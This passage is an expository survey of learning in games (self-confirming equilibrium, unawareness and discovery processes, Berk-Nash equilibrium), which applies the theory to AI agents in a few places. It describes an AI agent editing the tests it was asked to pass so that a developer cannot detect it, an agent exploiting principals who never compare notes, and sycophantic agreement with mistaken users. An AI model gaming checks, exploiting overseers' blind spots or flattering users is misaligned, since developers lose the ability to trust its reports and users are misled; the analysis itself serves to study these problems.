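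The 2016 paper contains a game in which a mistaken belief can last only if the player doesn't record its own moves. In a version of that game, a seller's agent opens half of its negotiations with a discount and half with a warranty. The buyers always sign after a discount and never after a warranty, but the company records only that half the negotiations succeed. That figure would also fit buyers who always sign after a warranty and never after a discount. Suppose the company believes that half the buyers are of each kind. Both openings then look equally good, so the even split is a best response, and the success rate stays at the expected 50%. The company could close every deal by always offering the discount. If it also recorded which opening the agent used in each negotiation, the mistake would not last.

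At the other extreme, feedback is equally informative whatever the player does. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of a firm that knows how price depends on total output. It can infer total output from the market price and subtract its own to find how much its rivals produced, however much it produced itself. If every player's feedback has this property, and every player observes its own payoff, self-confirming and Nash equilibrium coincide. Battigalli and colleagues call the property very strong. It fails in the supply negotiation, because a seller's agent learns how the buyer answers an open message only by sending one.

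### Two agents that would both cooperate

Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma again and again, with these payoffs in each round (the row player's first):

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The discount factor is 0.9, meaning each agent values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 times the same payoff now. This might be because each round has a 10% chance of being the last.

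Each agent in fact plays a wary form of tit-for-tat. It defects in the first round and afterwards repeats the other's last move, so it would answer cooperation with cooperation. But each believes that the other always defects. Against a constant defector, defecting every round is the best an agent can do, and tit-for-tat does exactly that. So both defect in every round, and every round fits both beliefs. Each agent's total, discounted to the start, is

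$$1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10.$$

This is a subjective equilibrium in Kalai and Lehrer's sense, but the two strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, since either agent could do much better against the other's true strategy. Two agents that really did defect unconditionally would be in a Nash equilibrium and would produce the same record of play.

An agent could find out which kind of partner it has by means of a probe, an action taken to see how the other responds, at some immediate cost. Suppose it cooperates once, defects in the next round while it watches the reply, and then cooperates for good if the other reciprocated. If the other plays tit-for-tat, the probe goes like this:

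| Round | Prober | Other agent | Prober's payoff | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 0 |
| 4 onwards | cooperates | cooperates | 3 a round | 0.729 × 30 = 21.87 |

The other agent defects in round 3 because it repeats the prober's round 2 defection. From round 4 on, the prober earns 3 a round forever, which is worth $3/(1-0.9)=30$ in round 4 and $0.9^3\times30=21.87$ in round 1. The prober's total over all rounds is 26.37, which is 16.37 more than constant defection earns.

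If the other agent always defects, the prober gets 0 instead of 1 in the first round, sees a defection in the second, and goes back to defecting. It loses 1. With a probability $p$ that the other reciprocates, the probe breaks even when

$$16.37\,p=1\times(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{17.37}\approx0.058.$$

An agent that gives its partner less than about a 6% chance of reciprocating expects to earn more by not probing. Its estimate then never changes, because both kinds of partner respond to defection by defecting. An agent that starts at 5% is still at 5% after a thousand rounds, while one that starts at 7% probes at the first opportunity and soon earns three times as much per round.

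The agent could also cooperate in the second round. That avoids provoking the partner and raises the gain to 17, but it also raises the loss against a constant defector by 0.9, to 1.9. The break-even chance of reciprocation rises to about 10%. Defecting while waiting for the reply is the better probe unless the agent already puts the chance of reciprocation above about 59%.

These calculations assume that only one agent probes. If both agents start the first probe in the same round, they both cooperate and then both defect in the next round to watch the reply. Each sees its cooperation met with defection, concludes that the other doesn't reciprocate, and goes back to defecting for good.

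Fudenberg and Levine compare non-Nash self-confirming equilibria with the bandit problem in statistics, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who settles on one machine learns its odds accurately but may never find out that another pays better.

Caution makes this worse. A player is averse to ambiguity if it dislikes options whose odds it doesn't know, beyond any ordinary dislike of risk. In the extreme case, it judges each option by the worst result its evidence allows. Such a player would never probe in the example above, whatever its hunch about its partner, because the worst result of probing is a loss of 1.

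Battigalli and colleagues (2015) prove that more aversion to ambiguity means more self-confirming equilibria, provided that players observe their own payoffs. In their example, a player can take a safe payment slightly above 1, or try to guess an opponent's choice of heads or tails in one of two games. The low-stakes game pays 2 for a correct guess and 1 for a wrong one, and the high-stakes game pays 4 or 0. A player who is neutral about ambiguity always picks the high-stakes game, because it expects to earn at least 2 on average by betting on the side it thinks is likelier. A moderately averse player may stay in the low-stakes game, where it has learned from experience to expect 1.5. An extremely averse player can take the safe payment forever and never learn how the opponent plays.

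### Would patient or careless players find out?

One objection is that mistaken beliefs like these are too fragile to matter, because sooner or later some player will cooperate and see what happens. Patient players have good reason to experiment, and careless ones will do it by accident.

The objection has strong support on patience. Levine and Fudenberg showed in their other 1993 paper that when players live long and are very patient, the steady states of learning come close to Nash equilibrium. Patience has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. The first probe breaks even at about a 22% chance of reciprocation when the discount factor is 0.7 and at about 0.5% when it is 0.99, and this threshold falls towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

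However, the theorem assumes that players start out giving some weight to every way their opponents might behave. An agent certain that its partner always defects has no reason to test this belief, no matter how patient it is.

Patience also helps players less if they seldom get to move. Suppose each player who gets to move in period $t$ experiments with probability $1/t$. The sum $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots$ grows without limit, so a player on the path never stops experimenting. But some players move only when somebody else has just experimented. They experiment with probability about $1/t^2$, and $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ adds up to only about 1.6, so on average they experiment fewer than two times, even over infinitely many periods.

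*Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2003) builds on this to explain why some false beliefs outlast others. Its example is the second law of Hammurabi, under which a person accused of a crime jumped into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house. If he survived, he took the accuser's house and the accuser was put to death. The law assumes that the river is more likely to drown the guilty than the innocent. Fudenberg and Levine ask why the authorities went to so much trouble when they could have taught people that lightning strikes criminals.

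Their answer depends on who gets to test each belief. If young people brought up to believe that lightning punishes crime are patient and rational, they will try a few crimes to see what happens. They discover that lightning strikes no more often than before, and the belief dies out. In the river case, the young who try crime meet honest accusers and learn that crime leaves them worse off. The false belief is about what would happen to someone who accused an innocent person, and only accusers can test it. Since crime is rare, accusers seldom get the chance, and what they learned would be of little use to them for years.

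Suppose, for illustration, that a crime is worth 2 to the criminal, a false accusation is worth 2 to the accuser, death is worth −10, and the river drowns half of those who jump in, guilty or not. An accuser who tells the truth has an even chance of death, for an average of −5. He believes that an innocent person always survives, so he expects a false accusation to bring $2-10=-8$ and tells the truth. A false accusation would actually bring $2-5=-3$, so he would do better to lie. His honesty makes crime worth $2-5=-3$ to the criminal, which is enough to deter it. If accusers learned the truth about the river, they would accuse the innocent, and crime would no longer be deterred.

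The paper proves that beliefs like this one can last among patient learners in a class of games where each player moves at most once per play. The lightning belief is false about what happens one step off the path, and the river belief about what happens two steps off. An AI agent assigned to report other agents' misconduct is in much the same position as the accuser. If misconduct is rare, the agent has few chances to learn how its overseer treats a false report.

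Accidental moves can give agents the same evidence as deliberate experiments. Suppose two agents are both defecting, each plays the move it did not intend in 1% of rounds, and each assigns a 5% probability to the other playing tit-for-tat rather than constant defection. One cooperates by accident, and the other cooperates in the next round. A tit-for-tat player would do so with probability 0.99, and a constant defector, which cooperates only by accident, with probability 0.01. The first agent's odds that the other reciprocates therefore rise from 5 to 95 to $5\times0.99$ to $95\times0.01$, which is a probability of about 84%, so a single slip can be enough to convince it.

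But an agent takes 100 rounds on average to make its first slip. If the discount factor of 0.9 represents a 10% chance that each round is the last, the relationship lasts only ten rounds on average. And an agent that gave no weight to the possibility that the other reciprocates would interpret every friendly reply as another slip.

Players learn more from accidents and experiments when they can also see the results of other players' games. Fudenberg and Levine's survey describes a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which players occasionally see how every game in the population ended that period, so a change in one player's behaviour can eventually correct everyone's beliefs.

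### Evidence from the laboratory

Experimenters can't detect a self-confirming mistake from behaviour alone, since people with correct beliefs may behave in the same way, so they have to measure beliefs separately. Oechssler and Schipper (2000) designed an experiment to do this in *Can You Guess the Game You're Playing?*. Their subjects repeatedly played two-player games with two actions per player, and were rewarded for correctly guessing the structure of their opponent's payoffs. The design tests whether people learn the relevant features of the game, such as which action is the opponent's best reply to each of their own, separately from whether they play as equilibrium predicts, regardless of what they have learned. Most experiments on learning combine these two questions.

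A subject who played the equilibrium action but guessed the payoffs wrong would be like the two guarded negotiators in the simultaneous game, who predict each other's moves correctly but misjudge what the other wants. The reward for guessing also gave subjects a reason to probe, which most players lack. If subjects still guessed wrong, that would be fairly strong evidence that ordinary play doesn't reveal what an opponent wants.

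In later experiments with two-by-two games, researchers told some subjects what their opponents preferred. Those subjects were significantly more likely to choose the equilibrium strategy. Players could solve these games by eliminating dominated strategies, which requires knowing the other player's preferences.

Some laboratory evidence also supports the heterogeneous version, in which people in the same role hold different beliefs because their choices have led them to see different parts of the game. According to Fudenberg and Levine, the additional departures from Nash outcomes that this version allows seem to occur when people play games with sequential moves.

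## When play reveals actions nobody had considered

The false beliefs in the last section lasted because play never contradicted them. Unawareness is often easier to end, because a player only has to see somebody take an action the player hadn't considered. This is why Schipper doubts that the solution concepts others had proposed for games with unawareness are equilibria. If rational play reveals a new action, the players can't play the same game again, so they can't reach an equilibrium by repeating it. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying".

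### A principal who delegates once

His first example is the principal who can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. ("Agent" has its usual meaning in economics here, somebody who works on a principal's behalf.) The agent can respond in three ways, labelled $\ell_2$, $r_2$ and $m_2$, and the principal has never thought of $m_2$. These are the payoffs in Schipper's 2018 version of the paper:

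| What happens | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The principal does the job herself | 1 | 7 |
| She delegates and the agent takes $\ell_2$ | 10 | 5 |
| She delegates and the agent takes $r_2$ | 5 | 6 |
| She delegates and the agent takes $m_2$ | 0 | 10 |

The principal believes that delegating will bring her at least 5 and doing the job herself will bring 1, so she delegates. If she also considers what the agent wants, she expects him to choose $r_2$. But the agent does best with $m_2$, so he chooses that instead, which gives him 10 and her 0.

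The principal now knows about $m_2$ and can see that the agent would take it again. The next time, she does the job herself and earns 1, while the agent earns 7. Neither has anything left to discover, so they continue this way.

Schipper deliberately made the game so simple that all the solution concepts in the literature lead to the same outcome, delegation followed by $m_2$. This is a good prediction of what happens the first time, but he objects to calling it an equilibrium because the principal would never delegate twice. In *Self-Confirming Games* (2017), he wrote that a player's picture of such a game "must" change after one round of play. By 2021 he had softened this to "may", which is more accurate because in some games with unawareness, rational play reveals nothing.

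The story also fits a developer and an AI agent, though this application is not Schipper's. Suppose a developer asks an AI agent for a program that passes a set of tests. She expects either an excellent program or an adequate one. It has never occurred to her that the agent could edit the tests. If the agent edits them and she notices, she will take that possibility into account in the next task.

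### What a resting point requires

Schipper extends self-confirming equilibrium to these games by adding a condition on awareness to the two familiar ones. For every player:

- **Constant awareness.** A single tree contains every information set the player occupies during actual play, including the one at the end.
- **Rationality on the path.** At each of those information sets, the player's action is a best response to its beliefs.
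- **Confirmed beliefs.** At the end, the player is certain that the others used strategies consistent with what it has observed, and it held the same belief throughout.

In the delegation game, players can meet the second and third conditions but not the first. The principal starts in the small tree, which lacks $m_2$. When the agent takes $m_2$, the principal's information set at the end of the game lies in the larger tree. Rational play always leads to the larger tree, so the game has no self-confirming equilibrium. An ordinary finite game always has one, because it has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming.

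The condition on awareness applies to each player separately, so players can see different parts of the game, and none of them needs to see all of it. If all players' information sets always lie in a single tree, a self-confirming equilibrium must exist, even when the tree omits moves that are physically possible. For example, if neither of two negotiators has ever thought of sending their limits to a neutral program, they are playing an ordinary game without that option.

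A player whose own awareness stays constant can also expect another player's awareness to change. Schipper constructs a game in which neither player discovers anything, but one believes that the other makes a discovery every time they play. He suggests that a stricter equilibrium concept could also require players to believe that one another's awareness is constant, although such an equilibrium would exist only in a narrower class of games.

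### From one game to the next

To follow players through a series of discoveries, Schipper defines the discovered version of a game. It has the same players, possible moves and payoffs as the original. Only the information sets change. For each player $i$, take every information set that the player occupied while the strategies $s$ were in use, and find the smallest tree rich enough to cover them all:

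$$T^i_s=\sup\{\,T : h_i\subseteq T \text{ for some information set } h_i \text{ that player } i \text{ occupied}\,\}.$$

Any of the player's information sets that lay in a poorer tree than this one now move up into it. For example, the principal's first information set moves from the small tree into the large one, so she is now aware of $m_2$ before she decides whether to delegate.

Discovering new actions doesn't make a player better at telling actions apart, so a principal who could not distinguish two of the agent's actions before still can't. Game trees that omit the discovered actions stay in the model, because a player who has discovered something may need to reason about players who haven't. Discovery depends only on the moves actually played, so two sets of strategies that produce the same moves lead to the same discovered version of the game.

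A discovery process repeats this step. The players play a game, their discoveries turn it into a new game, and they play that one. Each game is a state of a stochastic process, and a state that the process never leaves is called absorbing. An absorbing state here is a self-confirming game, because the players' moves never force them to revise how they understand the game.

Every discovery process ends in such a game. Players never lose awareness of an action, so the process can't return to a game it has left. Because the list of physically possible moves is finite, each player is unaware of only finitely many actions. Each round with a discovery makes at least one player aware of a missing action, so there can't be more such rounds than missing actions, added up across players. The delegation game has one missing action and one discovery.

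Players could make discoveries by acting irrationally, so Schipper focuses on discovery processes in which everyone's strategies are rationalizable, meaning that a rational player who believes the others are rational could choose them. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper had shown that every finite game with unawareness has such strategies. Schipper proves that for every such game, some rationalizable discovery process leads to a self-confirming game, which has a self-confirming equilibrium in rationalizable strategies.

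The proof of the theorem's second half starts from the final game, where rationalizable play reveals nothing and so each player stays in one tree. If we restrict the players to their rationalizable strategies, the restricted game has a Nash equilibrium because it is finite. No player can gain by switching to a strategy outside the restriction, because a best response to rationalizable play is itself rationalizable. The equilibrium is therefore also a Nash equilibrium of the unrestricted game, and so it is self-confirming.

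The proof also converts strategies that randomise over whole plans into strategies that randomise at each move. Foo and Schipper show that under unawareness this conversion requires a condition beyond perfect memory. This condition is that a player who is unaware of what happened earlier does not falsely believe that something else happened.

This is an existence result, so it doesn't imply that players will reach the particular equilibrium in the proof. Once in the final game, they may instead settle on another self-confirming equilibrium, with false beliefs about moves that nobody makes.

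### An opportunity that only one player can see

The delegation game ends with both players fully aware, but this is not typical. In Schipper's second example, after the agent takes $\ell_2$, the principal has a further choice between $y_1$, which leads to the same outcome as before, and $z_1$, which gives both players their highest payoff. The agent has never thought of $z_1$, and the principal has still never thought of $m_2$. The payoffs of 12 below are illustrative, and the others come from the first example.

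| What happens | Principal | Agent | Who is unaware of it at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal does the job herself | 1 | 7 | nobody |
| Delegation, $\ell_2$, then $y_1$ | 10 | 5 | nobody |
| Delegation, $\ell_2$, then $z_1$ | 12 | 12 | the agent |
| Delegation, $r_2$ | 5 | 6 | nobody |
| Delegation, $m_2$ | 0 | 10 | the principal |

The principal delegates again, since she expects at least 5. The agent thinks $\ell_2$ would give him 5, so he takes $m_2$, which gives him 10. The principal discovers $m_2$, but the agent discovers nothing, because he would have seen $z_1$ only by taking $\ell_2$.

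In the next round the principal sees the whole game. She also knows that the agent doesn't, and that he will take $m_2$ if she delegates. So she does the job herself, and they earn 1 and 7 in every round from then on, when they could have earned 12 each. The agent never gets to move again, so he can't find out about $z_1$. The principal would like to tell him, but they can't communicate in this game.

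The outcome changes if the agent takes $\ell_2$ by mistake in the first round. The principal answers with $z_1$, both earn 12, and the agent discovers $z_1$. From then on he takes $\ell_2$ on purpose, and she keeps delegating. She never learns about $m_2$, because he no longer has any reason to use it. This is a second resting point, in which the principal is the one who remains unaware, though this does not lower her payoff. The players become fully aware only if somebody acts irrationally again. If the agent took $m_2$ by mistake, the principal would discover it, but they would go back to earning 12 each.

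Greater patience would not lead the agent to try $\ell_2$ as an experiment. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent could weigh what it would lose by probing against its estimate of how likely the other was to reciprocate. Here the agent sees that $\ell_2$ yields 5 less than $m_2$, but he has no estimate of a possible gain to weigh against that loss.

Lasting unawareness can also be harmless. In the 2018 version of the paper, the principal's extra action always gives her a payoff of −1. She would never use it, so the agent never discovers it, and his ignorance doesn't affect what either of them does.

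### How much depends on the assumptions

Schipper assumes that players maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the effect on later ones. This keeps out the complications of repeated games, such as players who act in order to teach others or to keep something from them. How much the assumption matters depends on the payoffs. In the delegation game, even a patient agent would take $m_2$, because he earns 7 when the principal does the job herself and only 6 from $r_2$, so he doesn't mind losing the work. Suppose instead that he earns 5 when she does it herself. If he takes $m_2$, he gets 10 once and 5 in every later round. If he takes $r_2$, he gets 6 in every round. With discount factor $\delta$, holding back is better when

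$$\frac{6}{1-\delta}>10+\frac{5\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{that is, when } \delta>0.8.$$

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore never use $m_2$. The principal would keep delegating, earn 5 each round, and never learn what the agent could have done to her. If the agent knew which round was the last, he would use $m_2$ then.

Players can plan ahead within Schipper's framework if the whole sequence counts as a single game. He illustrates this with a two-evening version of the concert story. Ann has an outside option, worth 2 to her, that Ben has never heard of. On the first evening she takes it, which shows Ben that it exists. On the second evening she gives it up and comes to a concert. Ben now draws the same conclusion as when she kept the car, and joins her at Bach. With the earlier payoffs, Ann earns $2+3=5$. Once Ben knows about the option, she doesn't need to demonstrate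 it again, so if they repeat the two-evening game, both go to Bach each evening and she earns 6.

The participants in a discovery process stay the same. Schipper avoids random matching in a large population because everyone would then have to keep track of how awareness is distributed across it. If the agent in the first example met a new principal every day, it could take $m_2$ every day and catch each principal once, provided that the principals didn't talk to each other.

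Awareness also never shrinks in Schipper's model. In inductive game theory, developed by Mamoru Kaneko and Jeffrey Kline, players can instead forget features of a game that they rarely meet. Forgetting matters for AI agents that carry no memory from one task to the next. If such an agent plays the principal and hands parts of its work to other agents, it will delegate, discover $m_2$, and get 0 every time. Delegation followed by $m_2$, which Schipper does not count as an equilibrium, would then continue indefinitely unless somebody kept a record and gave it to the agent before the next task.

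The argument that the process must end assumes a fixed, finite list of possible actions. That assumption is reasonable for a contract with a few standard clauses, but less so for AI agents, whose developers regularly give them new tools and train new versions of them. Each change can restart the process after it has ended. If new actions become available faster than the players discover them, the players' views of the game may never stop changing.

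Finally, Schipper's players understand what they discover. They can miss parts of the game but don't imagine parts that aren't there, unlike the players in a 2009 model by Joseph Greenberg, Sudheer Gupta and Xiao Luo, each of whom may have in mind a game unrelated to the others'. Schipper's players also know their own payoffs at the end. Schipper admits that this can be implausible. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, did not immediately realise that the X-rays he had discovered were harmful. Schipper keeps the assumption because a game that ended before the players knew their own payoffs would leave out part of the situation.

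The case of the developer whose agent edits the tests depends largely on this assumption. Passing tests look the same whether the agent wrote an adequate program or changed what the tests check. The harm may appear only months later, when the program fails in use. If the developer sees only the test results, her picture can explain everything she sees at the end of the task, so she discovers nothing and delegates again. Or she might notice that the tests had changed but blame a software fault, which would add the wrong possibility to her picture.

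A player who suspects that his view of the game is missing something may investigate. A reviewer gave Schipper an example in which two players always earn the same amount. The second player can end the game immediately, for 4, or continue. If he continues, one of his actions appears to guarantee 3, and the others bring 5 or 0 depending on what his partner does. He would never continue just to take the 3, but that action can let his partner make a move that the second player doesn't know about and that is worth more than 4. If he doesn't suspect that anything is there, he never discovers the move. If he suspects something and guesses that it is worth enough, he tries the action and discovers it. If he guesses that it is worth little, he doesn't try the action, and he can go on suspecting without learning what he missed. In Schipper's framework, a sense that something is missing survives in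 equilibrium only when the player decides not to investigate.

### When views settle but play does not

Tada (2022), in *Unawareness of Actions and Myopic Discovery Process in Simultaneous-Move Games with Unawareness*, points out that Schipper does not show that play converges to any particular solution. In a discovery process, the players' views eventually stop changing, but this does not establish what they do afterwards. Schipper acknowledges leaving this part out and refers to existing work on learning in games without unawareness. Tada gives an example in which the omission matters.

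Elena and Filip play a version of matching pennies. Elena chooses $e_1$ or $e_2$, and Filip chooses $f_1$ or $f_2$. Elena wins 1 from Filip if the numbers match and loses 1 to him if they don't. Filip has never thought of $e_2$, so he expects $e_1$ and plays $f_2$. Elena knows the whole game, but she thinks Filip does too and that he expects her to play $e_2$. She therefore expects $f_1$ and plays $e_1$, so the numbers don't match and Filip wins.

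Elena's prediction was wrong, but she has not seen an action that was new to her. Neither player's view changes. If they keep reasoning from their views alone, as they do in Tada's version of a rationalizable process, they repeat the same moves and Elena loses every round. Their views have settled, but this is not a self-confirming equilibrium, because what Elena sees each round contradicts her belief. The difficulty comes from her mistake about what Filip is aware of. In Schipper's second example, by contrast, the principal correctly judges what the agent is missing.

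An actual Elena would presumably notice the pattern. Tada's own process, which he calls myopic, builds in a simple form of noticing, in which each player best responds to what the others did in the previous round. Elena now answers $f_2$ with $e_2$ and wins, and Filip discovers $e_2$. But play still doesn't settle:

| Round | Elena | Filip | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $e_1$ | $f_2$ | Filip |
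| 2 | $e_2$ | $f_2$ | Elena |
| 3 | $e_2$ | $f_1$ | Filip |
| 4 | $e_1$ | $f_1$ | Elena |
| 5 | $e_1$ | $f_2$ | Filip |

The fifth round is the same as the first, and the cycle continues forever.

A set of actions is closed under rational behaviour, or CURB, if players who expect one another to stay inside it have all their best responses inside it too. Tada's main result is that every myopic discovery process ends in a game where players' views no longer change and play stays within a CURB set. For each player, he counts only the actions that player is aware of, since nobody can use an action they haven't thought of.

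This result is more informative when the set is smaller. If the set contains a single combination of actions, play has settled completely. In matching pennies, the only CURB set is the whole game, so the result rules nothing out, and Tada notes that players may keep alternating among the actions in the set. Earlier work on games without unawareness reached the stronger conclusion that play ends up in a minimal CURB set, which has no smaller CURB set inside it. But that work allowed for occasional errors, which can break a cycle, and Tada's process doesn't include them.

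### Understanding the other player

Another of Tada's examples shows how the first round can decide where two players end up. Colin's payoff comes first:

| | David: $d_1$ | David: $d_2$ | David: $d_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colin: $c_1$** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, −1 |
| **Colin: $c_2$** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Colin: $c_3$** | −1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 2 |

Colin has never thought of his own $c_2$ or of David's $d_1$. David has never thought of his own $d_2$ or of Colin's $c_3$. Each assumes that the other sees the same table he does.

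Suppose Colin and David start with $c_1$ and $d_1$. Colin discovers $d_1$. Given the actions each can think of, $c_1$ and $d_1$ are best responses to each other, so they keep playing them and earn 3 each. If they start with $c_3$ and $d_3$ instead, David discovers $c_3$. These actions are also best responses to each other, so they keep playing them and earn 2 each, and Colin never learns that $d_1$ exists.

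In the better outcome, each player learns from experience to predict the other's next move correctly but cannot explain it. Colin knows about $d_2$ and assumes that David does too, so he cannot see why David keeps taking 3 when $d_2$ would bring him 5 against $c_1$. David is puzzled in the same way, because he thinks Colin is turning down 5 from $c_2$. Neither has ever thought of the action that he himself could use to exploit the other.

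In 2017 Yasuo Sasaki proposed a condition, stable belief hierarchies, that rules this outcome out. Each player's belief about what the others will do must be correct, and so must the beliefs that players attribute to one another, at every level. He proved this equivalent to what he calls cognitive stability. If a version of David in someone's beliefs sees a different table from the real David, cognitive stability requires that version to act exactly as the real David does. The outcome with 3 each fails because the David in Colin's mind would play $d_2$. The outcome with 2 each passes, so in this example players whose beliefs meet the condition earn less than players whose beliefs don't.

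Whether to require Sasaki's condition depends on what the players do with their beliefs. Schipper's three conditions require only that each player's own predictions about the others fit what it observes. This is enough if Colin cares only about David's next move. But if he wonders why David passes up 5, he may suspect that David doesn't know about $d_2$, or look for something he himself has missed. An outcome that meets Sasaki's condition gives the players no such reason to revise their beliefs. But the condition is harder to satisfy, and in some games with unawareness no outcome meets it.

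Sasaki starts with given views and asks whether play can be stable under them. In 2006, Jernej Čopič and Andrea Galeotti had instead let the equilibrium determine the views along with the play, so that what players are aware of has to fit what they do. As Schipper describes it, the resulting concept is very close to a self-confirming equilibrium in a self-confirming game, though they apply it only to games with simultaneous moves. They have no counterpart to the discovery process, so their approach identifies combinations of views and play that could last, but not which of them players would reach from a given start. Which one they reach can greatly affect their payoffs. In Schipper's second example, play can settle with only the agent unaware of something, with only the principal unaware, or with both fully aware. Each player gets 12 in the last two cases, but rational play from the original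 views leads to the first, where they get 1 and 7.

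## Learning when every available hypothesis is wrong

The two fictitious players described earlier saw every move and still never learned to coordinate, because each considered only hypotheses in which the other draws its actions from a fixed distribution. More data can only help a misspecified learner find the least wrong of its hypotheses, since none of them is correct. Economists have worked out how such a learner will behave in the long run.

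### The best-fitting wrong hypothesis

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give each player a set of hypotheses about what will follow from each of its own actions. They measure how badly a hypothesis fits by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If an outcome $y$ has true probability $Q(y)$, and hypothesis $\theta$ gives it probability $Q_\theta(y)$, the divergence is

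$$D(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\sum_y Q(y)\,\ln\frac{Q(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}.$$

The divergence of a hypothesis is the average natural logarithm of a ratio, where the ratio is an outcome's true probability divided by the probability the hypothesis gives it, and the average weights outcomes by their true probabilities. It is zero for a correct hypothesis and large for one that treats common outcomes as rare. If a buyer accepts 60% of offers, a hypothesis that it accepts 50% has a divergence of 0.02, and a hypothesis that it accepts 10% has a divergence of 0.75.

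What a player sees depends on what it does, so each action counts in proportion to how often the player takes it. If $\sigma(x)$ is the probability of action $x$, the overall misfit is

$$K(\sigma,\theta)=\sum_x \sigma(x)\,D\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

In a game, the true probabilities $Q$ also depend on what the other players do.

This measure is the right one for a learner who uses Bayes' rule, because each observation shifts the log odds between two hypotheses, on average, by the difference in their misfit. If one hypothesis has a misfit 0.1 lower than another, 100 observations multiply the odds in its favor by about 22,000. The learner therefore becomes nearly certain of the best-fitting hypothesis, whether or not it is true. The "Berk" in "Berk–Nash" refers to the statistician R. H. Berk, who studied this effect in 1966.

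The strategies $\sigma$ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if every player has a belief $\mu_i$ such that

1. the player's strategy is a best response to $\mu_i$, and
2. $\mu_i$ gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest possible misfit $K_i(\sigma,\theta)$.

Esponda and Pouzo illustrate this with a monopolist who has no costs and can charge 2 or 10. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one. She assumes that average sales at price $x$ are $a-bx$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values, 42 and 4, lie outside these ranges.

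If she always charges 2, her best fit is $a=40$ and $b=3$. This predicts exactly the 34 sales she sees, but it also predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so she raises the price. If she always charges 10, every best-fitting hypothesis predicts a revenue above 50 at the low price, compared with the 20 she is earning, so she lowers it again. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one, and believes that $a=40$ and $b=10/3$:

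| Price | Sales she expects | Average sales | Revenue she expects | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3 | 34 | 66.7 | 68 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 2 | 66.7 | 20 |

The seller thinks the two prices are equally good, so she is willing to alternate between them. Her belief is wrong about both prices, and because she charges both, her sales records contradict it. This could not happen in a self-confirming equilibrium, where players can be wrong only about things they never observe in play. She keeps her belief because every alternative she can consider fits the records worse.

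Esponda and Pouzo show that a Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming if the truth is among each player's hypotheses. If the data also determine what would follow from every action, including actions the player doesn't take, it is a Nash equilibrium.

### Evidence that depends on the learner's own behaviour

A misspecified learner can try every action regularly and still draw conclusions that depend on how often it tries each one. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the student, and then watches a second performance. The two performances are independent and his comments have no effect, but he assumes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of his comment plus chance. Students who did badly the first time usually do better the second time, and those who did well usually do worse, so he concludes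 that criticism helps and praise harms.

He also dislikes saying something untrue, and the more untrue it is, the more he dislikes it. Suppose he measures performance in standard deviations from the average, and each standard deviation of untruth lowers his utility by 1.81. In equilibrium, he criticises everything up to one standard deviation above the average, which is about 84% of performances. He believes criticism raises the next performance by 0.29 and praise lowers it by 1.53. When he praises fewer performances, the ones he praises are more exceptional, and the drop that follows them is larger.

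He could discover the mistake by using his records to compare how much students improve after terrible performances and after mediocre ones. He criticises both, so under all his hypotheses the average improvement should be the same. In fact, students improve far more after terrible performances.

Some mistakes of this kind don't lead to worse decisions. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who don't realise that the tax rate on extra income rises with income. One assumes that extra income is taxed at his average rate, which is lower than the true rate, so he works too much. The other assumes that the rate on extra income is constant, but estimates it from how his tax varies with small changes in his own income. His estimate is correct at the income he earns, so he works the right amount.

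The theory requires that at least one hypothesis allow for everything the player might observe. Otherwise, the player may be unable to apply Bayes' rule, and there may be no equilibrium. The theory therefore does not cover a player who sees an action that none of its hypotheses permits, as the principal did in Schipper's delegation game.

### Behaviour that keeps changing

Esponda and Pouzo prove that, in a version of the game with small random changes to payoffs, if players' behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. However, it may never settle down. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), by Esponda, Pouzo and Yuichi Yamamoto, develops tools for determining whether a single learner's behaviour settles down and what happens if it doesn't.

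A simpler approach is to ask which actions could keep recurring. Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, call a set of actions self-justifying if each action in it is a best response to some belief that best fits the data from play within the set. The actions in the largest such set are the Berk–Nash rationalizable ones. One finds this set by starting with all actions and repeatedly removing those that no belief could justify if it must best fit data from the remaining actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action a learner takes infinitely often belongs to this set, though the set may also include actions the learner eventually abandons. If only one action survives, behaviour converges to it.

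*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) applies this theory to AI agents, starting with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's model, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects the mistake, and the user approves or doesn't. The agent assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$, correcting wins it with probability $1-\theta$. This assumption rules out users who usually approve of both answers, or of neither.

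Suppose users really approve of 90% of corrections and 80% of agreeable answers. An agent that always agrees sees 80% approval and infers that corrections would win only 20%. So far this is like the guarded negotiators' mistake, but a few experiments would not end it. If the agent corrects users a tenth of the time, its best fit is

$$\theta=0.9\times0.8+0.1\times(1-0.9)=0.73.$$

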